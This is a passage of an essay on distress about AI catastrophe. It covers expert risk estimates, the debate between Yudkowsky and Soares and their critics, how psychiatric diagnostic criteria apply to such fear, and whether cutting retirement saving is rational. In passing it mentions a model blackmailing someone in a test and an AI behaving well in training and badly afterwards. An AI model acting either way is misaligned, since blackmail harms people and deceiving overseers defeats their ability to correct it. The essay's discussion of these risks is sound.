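Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are also distinct from forecasts of catastrophe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how hard it has become to find a task that colleagues are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of them expect it to surpass people at every mental task, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before", which needn't be inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought that AI able to do everything better than people would more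 likely turn out well than badly, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the institute's forecasts, the median chance of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2 per cent if progress is slow to 10 per cent if it is rapid. A surprisingly capable new model is therefore a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk, but a person who goes straight from "AI will soon outdo us" to "we are going to die" overlooks the experts' disagreement about whether the first would lead to the second.

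### The sceptics' case

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, call the threat to humanity imaginary. They argue that talk of it distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft, and that companies benefit from the distraction. They also say language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. That description is now hard to defend, since AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Their argument about priorities doesn't depend on that description, but it is about where to spend effort, and a real risk can still deserve less attention than another.

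Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a more detailed attack in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI unpredictable preferences very different from ours, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

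Barnett and colleagues say that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI models have alien motives. When a model blackmails someone in a test, Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a sign of such motives. When a model is helpful, they reply that its makers trained it to seem so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. Many motives could explain the cookies, and nobody should believe in a murder plot without specific evidence of one. They add that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so even bad behaviour is poor evidence of alien motives.

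Barnett and colleagues also reject two steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only alter genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, whose values usually resemble those of the people around her. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that humanity gets only one try, because an AI able to kill everyone would succeed on its first attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to win, so engineers can find and correct faults, as they did with cars and planes.

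The essay's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangers wouldn't show up in weak systems. If a person can think of a way for an AI to behave well in training and badly afterwards, a more capable AI may think of it too, so the good behaviour of a weaker AI that can't think of it is little reassurance. Another commenter thought the argument about alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

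It is reasonable to take warnings of a disaster seriously before it happens. But if helpful behaviour is no evidence of safety because training produced it, Yudkowsky and Soares can't be confident of doom on the strength of a few failures either. This objection most weakens estimates near certainty, such as the more than 95 per cent that *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives for Yudkowsky. It is a much weaker objection to someone who says 10 per cent because she doesn't know whether the middle period will be long enough. Barnett and colleagues don't know that either, and their confidence in gradual correction also can't be tested on systems that nobody has built.

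### Three reference estimates and one patient

Suppose Ines, a librarian, tells a therapist that she sees a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity this century, and that she feels afraid most days. Whether her fear counts as excessive depends on what the therapist compares it with.

If therapists judge Ines's fear of AI catastrophe against their own estimates of the risk, the verdict depends on which therapist she sees. Clinicians routinely use their own estimates, and this works for a fear of lifts because nearly everyone agrees on how dangerous lifts are. Ines puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. A therapist who puts it at one in a thousand will find that she overestimates it two hundredfold, and may call this catastrophizing, while a colleague who puts it at 30 per cent will find that she slightly underestimates it. Ines's behaviour is the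 same in both cases, and neither therapist has any special knowledge of AI.

An average of experts removes that accident but requires choosing which average to use and whom to count as an expert. Ines's 20 per cent is four times the median of the 2023 survey but only slightly above its mean. It is more than fifty times the 2022 superforecasters' estimate, although they were forecasting only extinction. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that most AI researchers aren't experts on safety, much as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put emergency exits. He has a point, but people who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, so an average of safety researchers would be too high for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The fairest verdict by this method is that Ines's estimate is high but well within the range of expert opinion.

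Even if 20 per cent is too high an estimate of the chance of extinction, Ines may not be too afraid, because the levels of fear that are reasonable at 5 per cent probably overlap a good deal with those that are reasonable at 20.

The third method is to ask how Ines reached her estimate. In one version, she read Yudkowsky and Soares, then their critics, noticed that the surveys disagreed, and settled on 20 per cent while admitting that she might be wrong. She would lower her estimate if governments agreed on a slowdown. In another version, she spent a fortnight watching videos about Coxon's resignation and raised her estimate with each one until it reached 20 per cent, though they all repeated the same announcement. She can't name anyone who disagrees. Her belief is reasonable only in the first version.

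This method is the best suited to judging a person, because the therapist judges Ines only on what she could have known. It also takes the most work, and a clever person can reason carefully to an absurd conclusion. The method doesn't settle how much fear is too much, either. If Ines reached her estimate soundly, the therapist can take 20 per cent as given and ask whether her fear is out of proportion to that. If she didn't, he needs some idea of what a reasonable person with her evidence would believe, and he will have to go back to the experts to find out.

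### Deferring to experts who disagree

Ines can't judge for herself whether training a network is more like evolution or more like raising a child, so she has to defer to people who have studied the question, and they haven't reached a consensus. Depending on whom she trusts, she could defensibly put the risk anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. To go much lower, to LeCun's estimate, or much higher, to Yudkowsky's, she would need her own reasons to think that most of those people are wrong.

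Her surroundings will mislead her about what others think of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer, before the event began, was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who go to an event on AI risk are not a random sample, but someone who spends her evenings among them could easily mistake their view for the informed one.

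Asking a chatbot about the risk won't help much. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the surveys of experts. If Ines asks three chatbots and they agree, their answers mostly repeat the same polls and leave out the disagreement among the people polled.

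She doesn't need an exact number to know roughly how to feel. Even 0.38 per cent is nearly four chances in a thousand, a worse risk than the lottery in which Fritz thought some anxiety fitting, so she needn't accept that all fear of AI is silly. She also needn't be terrified because of a survey. Moving from 8 per cent to 15 would probably change neither how much fear is fitting nor what she does, so she loses little by keeping her estimate when another insider announces a different one.

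## What diagnostic criteria say when the feared event is plausible

Clinicians diagnose mental disorders using two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR of 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh revision. Neither lists a disorder specific to fear of AI, so a psychiatrist who sees Daniel or Marta has to check whether their symptoms fit a diagnosis written for other problems. Most of the criteria don't depend on how likely the feared event is. The few that do require her to judge the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, which her training doesn't help her do.

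### Generalized anxiety disorder, criterion by criterion

Generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) is the diagnosis that most closely matches persistent worry. According to the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety*, the DSM requires excessive worry about a number of events or activities, difficulty controlling it, at least three of six associated symptoms over six months or more, and significant distress or impairment. The ICD-11 definition, which the French medical catalogue CISMeF reproduces in *Generalised anxiety disorder*, is similar but looser.

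Veterans Affairs Canada's *Entitlement Eligibility Guideline (EEG)*, using wording from the DSM, defines worry as excessive when it is "out of proportion to the actual likelihood or impact of the anticipated event". This is the one GAD criterion that depends directly on how dangerous AI is, and it is hard to apply. A psychiatrist who went by impact could never call worry about human extinction excessive, because no amount of worry is out of proportion to that impact. If she went by likelihood, she would need an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree enormously about that. The DSM has no rule for combining likelihood and impact.

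The DSM also doesn't specify who should decide whether worry is excessive, as Ruscio, Rassaby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The case for eliminating excessive worry as a requirement*. In the surveys they analysed, interviewers asked people whether their own worry had ever been "excessive or unreasonable or a lot stronger than it should have been". Daniel, who thinks his daughter has a one in ten chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would probably say no. A man with the same symptoms who half suspects he is being silly would say yes, and only he would meet the criterion. Self-report therefore tends to exempt the people who are most convinced, whether or not they have good reasons. If the psychiatrist decides instead, her own view of AI affects the judgment. Ruscio and colleagues report that clinicians often disagree about whether worry is excessive, and that diagnoses are more consistent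 without the criterion. Earlier editions of the DSM also referred to "unrealistic" worry, but the fourth edition dropped the term.

She can avoid part of the problem by asking what else Daniel worries about. Veterans Affairs Canada lists the DSM's typical examples, which include work, money, health, misfortune to one's children and "minor matters". If Daniel also lies awake over an overdue library book, she can tell that he worries too much without having an opinion about AI.

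Difficulty controlling worry is easier to judge than excessiveness. The person can't put the worry aside when he wants to, and it keeps interrupting what he is doing. This can happen as easily with a real danger as with an imaginary one. Daniel seems able to control his worry during the day but not at night. Difficulty of control may also be more useful for judging how ill someone is. In a study of patients with anxiety and mood disorders, Rutter found that excessiveness predicted how anxious, depressed and stressed patients said they were, while uncontrollability predicted how severe clinicians judged their condition and how many diagnoses they had.

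The DSM requires worry on more days than not for six months. A person whose fear began with Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 couldn't meet that requirement before March 2027. The ICD-11 requires only "several months", and *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders* notes that this replaced the previous edition's strict six-month minimum. A long duration normally helps distinguish a disorder from a reaction to a passing problem. It helps less with fear of AI, because the danger, if there is one, won't have passed in six months.

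Distress about AI catastrophe fits the criteria for generalized anxiety disorder least well on the range of worries. The DSM requires worry about "a number of events or activities", and the ICD-11 requires worry about "multiple everyday events", most often family, health, finances, and school or work. Human extinction is a single event, and not an everyday one. In the WHO interviews that Ruscio and colleagues used, only people who named more than one topic were asked whether their worry was excessive. Someone who worried all day about AI and nothing else would not have received a diagnosis from that part of the interview, however severe their distress.

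A psychiatrist could stretch the criterion by dividing the fear into parts. Daniel worries that his daughter won't grow up, that there is no point in paying into a pension, and that it would be wrong to have another child, which might count as family and finances. But almost any large fear can be divided this way, so the requirement would exclude hardly anyone. The ICD-11 has a more natural alternative because it also accepts "general apprehension", or free-floating anxiety, which could describe someone whose dread began with AI and has since spread to everything. The DSM has a residual label, "other specified anxiety disorder", for people who miss the diagnosis only because they have a single worry.

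The textbook publisher Macmillan lists six associated symptoms: restlessness, tiring easily, trouble concentrating, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep. None depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone in Daniel's position could meet the threshold of three fairly easily, because a man who wakes at four most nights is likely to be tired and irritable by the afternoon. The threshold still excludes some people, such as those described in *Characteristics of worry in Generalized Anxiety Disorder* who worry excessively but have too few other symptoms.

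The last main criterion is distress *or* impairment, so Daniel's distress can be enough even though he does a full day's work. Marta would meet it on both counts. Ruth, who holds the same belief but sleeps well, wouldn't meet it. A clinician also has to rule out other causes, such as an overactive thyroid, and other disorders that explain the symptoms better. For example, Owen's recurring panic attacks may be panic disorder, and compulsive checking of the news might point to obsessive-compulsive disorder.

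### Other diagnoses a clinician might consider

Adjustment disorder suits a single worry better. In the DSM, it is an emotional or behavioural reaction that begins within three months of an identifiable stressor and causes either marked distress out of proportion to the stressor or significant impairment. Because either is enough, a psychiatrist can find this criterion met when someone has stopped going to work, without judging whether his distress is out of proportion to the danger from AI. The ICD-11 emphasises preoccupation with the stressor and a failure to adapt that impairs the person's life. Both manuals require a stressor that has already occurred. The catastrophe hasn't happened, so the stressor would have to be an event such as Coxon's announcement or a friend's warning. The diagnosis is therefore more plausible for someone who suddenly became unable to cope in September than for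 Daniel, whose fear has built up over years.

A specific phobia is an intense fear of a particular object or situation, such as dogs or flying. The object or situation almost always causes immediate fear, and the person avoids it or endures it with dread. The fear must be out of proportion to the actual danger. People don't encounter human extinction in daily life, so the diagnosis is a poor match for most distress about AI doom. It might fit a woman who panics whenever a colleague opens a chatbot. The relevant danger would then be the danger from that chatbot, which is small even if she is right to put p(doom) at 50 per cent.

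Neither the ICD-11 nor the DSM requires sadness to be out of proportion to a person's circumstances for a diagnosis of depression. *The development and initial validation of self‐report measures of ICD‐11 depressive episode* quotes the ICD-11 definition, which requires low mood or loss of interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, along with other symptoms such as feelings of worthlessness, hopelessness, changes in appetite or sleep, and fatigue. The DSM is more exact and requires five of nine symptoms. Hopelessness is harder to interpret in a person who expects the world to end, because she may call the future hopeless simply to state what she expects. But that belief doesn't by itself cause a loss of appetite or feelings of worthlessness.

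Delusional disorder involves one or more delusions lasting at least a month in the DSM, or three months in the ICD-11, in someone who is otherwise fairly unaffected. The DSM describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler (2026) quote and criticise this definition in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They point out that a delusion can lack the usual marks, such as certainty, and that the definition doesn't reliably separate delusions from religious experiences or conspiratorial thinking. They also consider it superficial to treat a delusion as just a false belief. In their view, psychosis involves a wider loss of contact with the world a person shares with others.

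The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, on whom Nielsen and Osler draw, observed that a man's delusion that his wife is unfaithful remains a delusion even if she is. Similarly, if a man thinks a superintelligence is already rewriting his letters, a real danger from AI wouldn't show that he is well. But a high p(doom) isn't in itself a sign of psychosis. Ines, the librarian, doesn't hold a fixed belief, because she would lower her estimate if governments agreed on a slowdown. Many researchers and members of the public also take the danger seriously.

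| Diagnosis | What depends on the real danger | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety disorder | Whether the worry is excessive | Control, duration, range of worries, bodily symptoms, distress or impairment |
| Adjustment disorder (DSM) | Whether distress is out of proportion to the stressor | Timing; impairment, which is enough without disproportion |
| Specific phobia | Whether fear is out of proportion to the object | Immediate fear, avoidance, duration, distress or impairment |
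| Depression | Nothing | Every criterion |
| Delusional disorder | Nothing directly, though judging whether a belief is fixed requires a view of the evidence | Duration, how the person holds the belief |

### Expectable responses and unpopular opinions

The DSM also has a general definition of mental disorder that applies to all its diagnoses. A disorder is a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotions or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in underlying psychological, biological or developmental processes. The definition excludes an "expectable or culturally approved response" to a common stressor or loss, such as the death of a loved one.

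It is unclear whether fear of AI catastrophe qualifies for this exclusion. Hearing that experts think everyone may die is now common, but an "expectable" response could mean either what most people feel or what it would be reasonable to feel. Many Americans seem to believe in the danger without much distress, so disabling terror is not the usual response. A defender of Daniel could reply that most of those people have barely thought about it, so their calm is weak evidence of how people react once they take the danger seriously. Cultural approval varies between groups. Some circles of AI researchers and their friends may treat dread as a sign of good sense, but even they probably wouldn't approve of Marta leaving her post unopened for months.

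The DSM also excludes from its definition of mental disorder any political, religious or sexual behaviour that society disapproves of, and any conflict between a person and society, unless it results from a dysfunction in the person. This protects dissent from abuses like those in the Soviet Union, where psychiatrists confined political dissidents to hospitals with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", and some treated the wish to reform society as a symptom. Under the DSM's rule, resigning from an AI company and denouncing it doesn't make an engineer ill, even if everything she says about AI is wrong. The manual doesn't support Hamiel's talk of an "AI psychosis factory" unless he can identify a dysfunction in Coxon.

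People in real danger can still develop a mental disorder, even though the diagnostic criteria exclude expectable responses. Axinn and colleagues (2023) used WHO surveys to compare about 2,100 people who had lived through civil violence with about 16,000 who hadn't. The exposed group was 1.8 times as likely to develop an anxiety disorder and 1.5 times as likely to develop a mood disorder. The extra risk lasted for more than two decades where the conflict went on, but not after the hostilities ended. So researchers do diagnose disorders in people who have very good reasons to be afraid. Some of those diagnoses may be wrong, and the requirement that worry be excessive is one of the few safeguards against such mistakes.

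### What happens without the excessiveness requirement

Ruscio and colleagues (2005) tested how much the excessiveness requirement matters. They used data from a face-to-face survey of a representative sample of American adults, conducted between 2001 and 2003, which used structured interviews to determine who met the DSM criteria of the time. They compared people who met every criterion for GAD except excessiveness with people who had the full diagnosis and with everyone else.

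Dropping the requirement that worry be excessive raised the share of Americans who had ever had generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) by about 40 per cent. The added cases were somewhat milder, with a later onset, a shorter duration, less severe symptoms and fewer additional disorders. But the people affected were still substantially impaired, and many had sought treatment. They were also much like people with excessive worry in their social background and in how often GAD ran in their families.

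The 2024 study by Ruscio and colleagues repeated the comparison with 133,614 adults in 25 countries. This time, lifetime prevalence rose from 2.6 to 4.0 per cent without the requirement. Some of the main comparisons were:

| | No GAD | All criteria except excessiveness | Full GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a parent with GAD | 1.9% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Later developed another mental disorder | 28.2% | 73.7% | 87.1% |
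| Had sought treatment for GAD | – | 43.4% | 51.6% |
| Days in the past year totally unable to carry on as normal because of GAD (those ill that year) | – | 30 | 33 |

Some of this similarity follows from the design, because both groups had to be distressed or impaired to qualify. The findings on family history and later illness are more informative because the selection didn't guarantee them. People whose worry was not excessive were also six times as likely as people without GAD to later have suicidal thoughts.

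Nearly a third of the people with non-excessive worry worried about the health and welfare of people they loved, compared with about a quarter of those with full GAD. They were less likely to worry about "everything". Their illness could begin at almost any age, whereas excessive worry usually began in adolescence or early adulthood. They made up 44 per cent of cases in poorer countries and 34 per cent in richer ones. We would expect these differences if many of them were reacting to real trouble, but the study can't confirm that they were. It classed worry as "non-excessive" when the person denied having worried too much, and some lifelong worriers may have had nothing to compare themselves with.

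Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the DSM should drop the requirement that worry be excessive. The ICD-11 instead added the word "excessive" to its definition of generalized anxiety disorder (GAD), despite criticism, perhaps because of fears that doctors would otherwise diagnose ordinary worry. *Anxiety and Fear-Related Disorders in the ICD-11* reports a study in which clinicians around the world diagnosed written cases. Those using the new guidelines identified GAD more accurately than those using the old ones, but they still had trouble telling disorder from normality in people whose anxiety fell just short of the threshold.

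The case for dropping the requirement is stronger for AI doom distress than for most worries, since hardly anyone can say with authority how likely catastrophe is. But dropping it would not be enough for a person who worries only about AI to meet the criteria, because they also require a range of worries. The studies can't show how ill such people are, because the WHO interviews screened them out.

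### Whether a disorder requires a malfunction

The DSM says that a disorder reflects a dysfunction but doesn't explain how to recognise one. In the best-known attempt to do so, Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction". He defines a dysfunction as the failure of some mechanism in a person to do what natural selection shaped it to do. In his account, whether a mechanism has failed is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer, while harm depends on a society's values. Illiteracy is harmful in a modern society, but an illiterate man has a disorder only if his illiteracy comes from a dysfunction, and not if he just never went to school.

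Fear presumably evolved to alert people to danger and prepare them for it. Daniel became afraid after hearing from apparently well-informed people that something might kill his daughter. His fear seems to be working as it should, even if those people turn out to be mistaken. So on Wakefield's account, whether Daniel is ill doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Owen is more likely to have a dysfunction, since he panics about whatever is in the news.

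Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz used this account to criticize psychiatric diagnosis. *The Loss of Sadness* (2007) argued that the DSM's criteria for depression turn normal sorrow into illness by counting symptoms without regard to what caused them. *All We Have to Fear* (2012) made the same argument about anxiety. Horwitz and Wakefield point out that many people fear snakes, heights or speaking before strangers, and that such fears once protected our ancestors. These fears are often out of proportion to the danger in a modern city, but that doesn't mean a psychological mechanism has failed. So a fear can be unfitting and imprudent without being a disorder. In their view, surveys that count symptoms without asking about context will find far more mental illness than there is.

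This is a serious objection to the reform that Ruscio and colleagues want, because the reform would extend the diagnosis to people whose anxiety may be a natural response to hardship. They acknowledge the dispute, but reply that a psychiatrist can diagnose depression without showing that the sadness is excessive, and they see no reason to treat anxiety differently. Their demand for consistency is fair, though Horwitz and Wakefield would meet it by tightening the criteria for depression.

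A more basic reply is that people can deserve treatment without any malfunction. Doctors relieve the pain of childbirth, though labour isn't a disease. Wakefield can accept this, since his account defines disorder and doesn't forbid doctors to help people who have none. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the effects of the label. Ruscio and colleagues emphasize that access to care depends on a diagnosis, and they worry that clinicians will overlook poor patients whose anxiety seems understandable. Similarly, a therapist who is himself frightened of AI might tell Marta that anyone paying attention would feel as she does, and send her home without treatment. But Daniel may take a diagnosis to mean that his view of AI is a symptom, and then avoid a doctor who could help him sleep.

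Horwitz and Wakefield's argument also implies that it is often sensible to wait, because natural distress tends to fade when circumstances improve. This is good advice after a divorce but less useful when the threat may last for decades. Axinn and colleagues found that the added risk of disorder could persist for more than two decades while a conflict went on. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the mechanism behind a particular patient's fear is working properly, but a psychiatrist can find out much sooner whether the patient is eating and sleeping.

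### Two patients with the same p(doom)

Suppose Marta and Daniel, who both put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten, see the same psychiatrist in the same week. Marta talks mainly about AI. When the psychiatrist asks about the rest of her life, Marta says she has been low nearly every day for months, has lost interest in her choir, sleeps until noon, has lost a good deal of weight without trying, and thinks she is worthless. She has also stopped working. The psychiatrist diagnoses major depression because Marta has five symptoms, is clearly impaired, and shows no sign of a medical cause or another disorder that would explain the symptoms.

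The clinician did not need to decide whether Marta's estimate of one in ten was reasonable. The diagnosis would have been the same if Marta had said one in a thousand or one in two. Proof that AI was perfectly safe would not change the diagnosis either, although it might help Marta recover.

Daniel is frightened too, but he enjoys his daughter's company, eats normally and works. AI is the only thing he worries about persistently, so he doesn't meet the criteria for GAD, and his fear goes back too far for the psychiatrist to connect it to a recent stressor. But he wakes at four and lies there until morning, which counts as trouble sleeping. The DSM allows a diagnosis of insomnia disorder when trouble sleeping occurs at least three nights a week for three months, despite the chance to sleep, and causes significant distress or impairment. If no other condition explains it, the psychiatrist can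 diagnose and treat insomnia without discussing superintelligence, unless Daniel wants to.

The odds of catastrophe would matter more if Daniel also worried uncontrollably about his mortgage and about every cough his daughter had. He might then meet all the other criteria for GAD, and the psychiatrist would have to decide whether his worry is excessive. If his worries about the mortgage and the coughs are plainly exaggerated, she can make the diagnosis on those grounds. If the family really is about to lose its house and the child really is ill, the diagnosis depends on whether his worry is out of proportion. Under the change that Ruscio and colleagues propose, she wouldn't have to judge that.

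### Labels specific to AI

The best-known new labels for AI-related distress describe problems other than fear of catastrophe. "AI replacement dysfunction" concerns people who have lost their work to AI or fear that they will, so it would apply to the translator with falling orders but not to Daniel. "AI psychosis" usually refers to people who develop or strengthen delusions during long conversations with chatbots.

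The label "AI psychosis" could also be applied to people distressed about AI catastrophe. Nielsen and Osler quote Yeung and colleagues' definition, which covers any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. Taken literally, it would include a woman who spent a weekend asking a chatbot about human extinction and came away more anxious. Nielsen and Osler object that worsening worry and insomnia in someone with generalized anxiety disorder don't amount to psychosis, since such a patient hasn't lost touch with reality and often knows that her anxiety is a problem.

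They also give a reason to be wary of any diagnosis named after AI. Following Jaspers, they distinguish the content of an experience, which is what it is about, from its form, such as a memory or a hallucination. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. A diagnosis of "AI doom disorder" would group Marta's depression, Daniel's sleeplessness and Owen's panic together because all three people talk about AI, though what would help one of them might do little for the others. Researchers could still use a common term to count people who are distressed about AI catastrophe, as long as they didn't treat it as a diagnosis.

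## When life decisions based on AI doom count as impairment

Marta stopped paying into her pension when she stopped working. Nate Soares hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for ten years. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, he told The Atlantic's podcast that AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within the next decade. Their savings records might look alike, but if someone proved tonight that AI was safe, Soares could start contributing again next month, while Marta still couldn't go to work on Monday.

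Impairment is the loss of an ability, so deciding not to use an ability isn't impairment. But people often make such decisions while frightened. A psychiatrist who hears only that a patient has left university or decided against having children can't tell whether the patient is acting on a belief or has stopped coping.

### What people report giving up

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, sometimes hears from people so sure that AI will kill them within ten or twenty years that they have stopped all long-term planning, including saving for retirement. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he also hears from people who have stopped saving because they expect AI to bring abundance.

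The title of *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates what the post reports. Its author recalls a cheerful AI alignment researcher saying at a London party in the summer of 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Two readers replied that they were still paying into theirs. A third, struck by the latest AI models, regretted having put any money in.

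Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, dropped out because she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, citing Forbes). She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed a safety researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry, who saw about a 50 per cent chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities, and was building a shelter against engineered diseases for less than $10,000. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) republished Price's report in Chinese, with a summary that also mentions a divorce over AI risk and people freezing their eggs.

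Nobody can estimate from these stories how common such decisions are. Reporters seek out people like Soares because they are unusual, and most of the people described work on AI safety or know people who do. The pension story is one person's memory of what another said about his colleagues, and Chollet gives no number.

The larger surveys measure worries about work, not extinction. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) draws on a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads, questioned in December 2024 and again a year later. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were more likely than others to expect to save less. The survey in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) also covers work rather than extinction.

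Better evidence that fear of catastrophe affects saving comes from research on nuclear war. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* uses telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who had a greater fear that nuclear war was likely were less likely to be saving, even after adjusting for demographic, economic and psychological differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty OECD countries between 1981 and 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of the population who thought a world war likely.

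Other differences between the countries probably explain part of the international result. If only those extra believers saved less, each would have had to cut their saving by about 41 per cent of their income, which is implausibly large. The 1990 surveys are more convincing because they compare individuals. They suggest that saving less is a fairly ordinary response to a possible catastrophe, and therefore a poor sign of illness.

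### How much less to save

A simple model can estimate roughly how much less a person should save. Suppose a woman earns all her money in the first half of her adult life and lives on her savings in the second. Let *p* be the chance that she lives to need the money, so a higher p(doom) means a lower *p*. She saves a share *s* of her earnings and spends the rest.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a person's spending adds the same amount of satisfaction whether she starts out rich or poor. If there is no interest and she doesn't prefer to have things sooner, she should choose *s* to maximise

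ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*)

Saving a little more costs her satisfaction now at the rate 1/(1 − *s*), and adds expected satisfaction later at the rate *p*/*s*. She has found the best share when the two rates are equal, which gives

*s* = *p*/(1 + *p*)

The last column of the table shows the same proportional cuts for someone who would save $500 a month if she were sure she would need the money.

| Chance of living to need the money | Share saved | Monthly saving |
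|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500 |
| 0.9 | 47% | $474 |
| 0.5 | 33% | $333 |
| 0.1 | 9% | $91 |

The 50 per cent in the first row comes from dividing life into two equal halves, with earnings only in the first, so it isn't advice about real salaries. The model is more useful for showing how slowly the share saved falls as the chance of catastrophe rises. Daniel, who puts that chance at one in ten, has a reason to save about 5 per cent less. The pension post's writer, whose own estimate was "maybe like 20%", has a reason to save about 11 per cent less. To justify cutting her saving to a tenth of the normal amount, the woman in the model would have to be nearly certain of doom, with only about a 5 per cent chance of living to need the money.

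Soares isn't that certain. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him from the same interview as saying "I don't think it's inevitable," and he thinks people could still stop the race to build dangerous AI. Suppose he puts the risk at exactly 50 per cent over ten years and would retire in thirty. If the danger stays constant, he has a one in eight chance of reaching retirement, and under the formula he should save about 22 per cent of the normal amount. If all the danger falls in the first decade, his chance is one in two and he should save about 67 per cent. Either way he should still save something, but the formula ignores what he already owns.

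### What the calculation leaves out

Other income in old age makes a large difference. Suppose the woman will also receive a state pension worth a fifth of her lifetime earnings. The best share to save is then (*p* − 0.2)/(1 + *p*), which is 40 per cent if she is sure to need the money and nothing once *p* falls to 0.2. She could therefore sensibly stop saving once the chance of doom reaches 80 per cent. Soares's old 401(k) might also make it sensible for him to stop saving, depending on how much is in it.

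Interest doesn't affect the result. It makes each dollar saved worth more, but she also needs to save fewer of them, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel out. If she dreads poverty more than logarithmic utility implies, she should save more than the amount in the table.

The model also assumes that money will be as useful in the future as it is now. Elon Musk thinks AI will create such abundance that retirement savings won't matter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that people who expect the wealthy to end up controlling most of the labour that AI performs have an incentive to save more before that happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers how far financial markets could protect households that AI makes poorer. Savings are useful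 only if the saver survives, so someone who expects AI to be either fatal or transformative should consider what her life would be like in the futures where she survives. In some of them, she may have no job and need all her savings.

Extinction also differs from an ordinary death because it leaves no heirs. Daniel's daughter would inherit his savings if he died in a car crash, but not if AI killed everyone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a risk of extinction always makes people more impatient to consume, whereas having children can at least partly offset the effect of a person's own mortality. So an extinction risk gives Daniel a somewhat stronger reason to spend now than an equal risk that only he dies.

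In the model, saving too little does more harm than saving too much. A woman who saves half her earnings and then dies in a catastrophe has missed some pleasures. If she saves 9 per cent and survives, she must live for decades on a tenth of her former spending. The formula already allows for this if *p* is right, but if she isn't sure of her forecast, she has a reason to choose arrangements she can change. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, another thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, is still saving for retirement but spends more freely and throws more parties. Another contributor recommends a Roth account, a US retirement account funded from taxed income. Savers can withdraw their contributions early, so even someone who expects the world to end by 2030 loses little by using one.

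### Degrees and children

A student can't scale back a degree slightly to match a small risk, so she has to decide whether to stay or leave. Evan Hubinger estimates a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, she has about a 96 per cent chance of living through a four-year course, so fear of dying before graduation is a weak reason to drop out. Blair seems to have a much higher estimate, since she told Forbes that she expects extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios", though that quote gives no timeframe.

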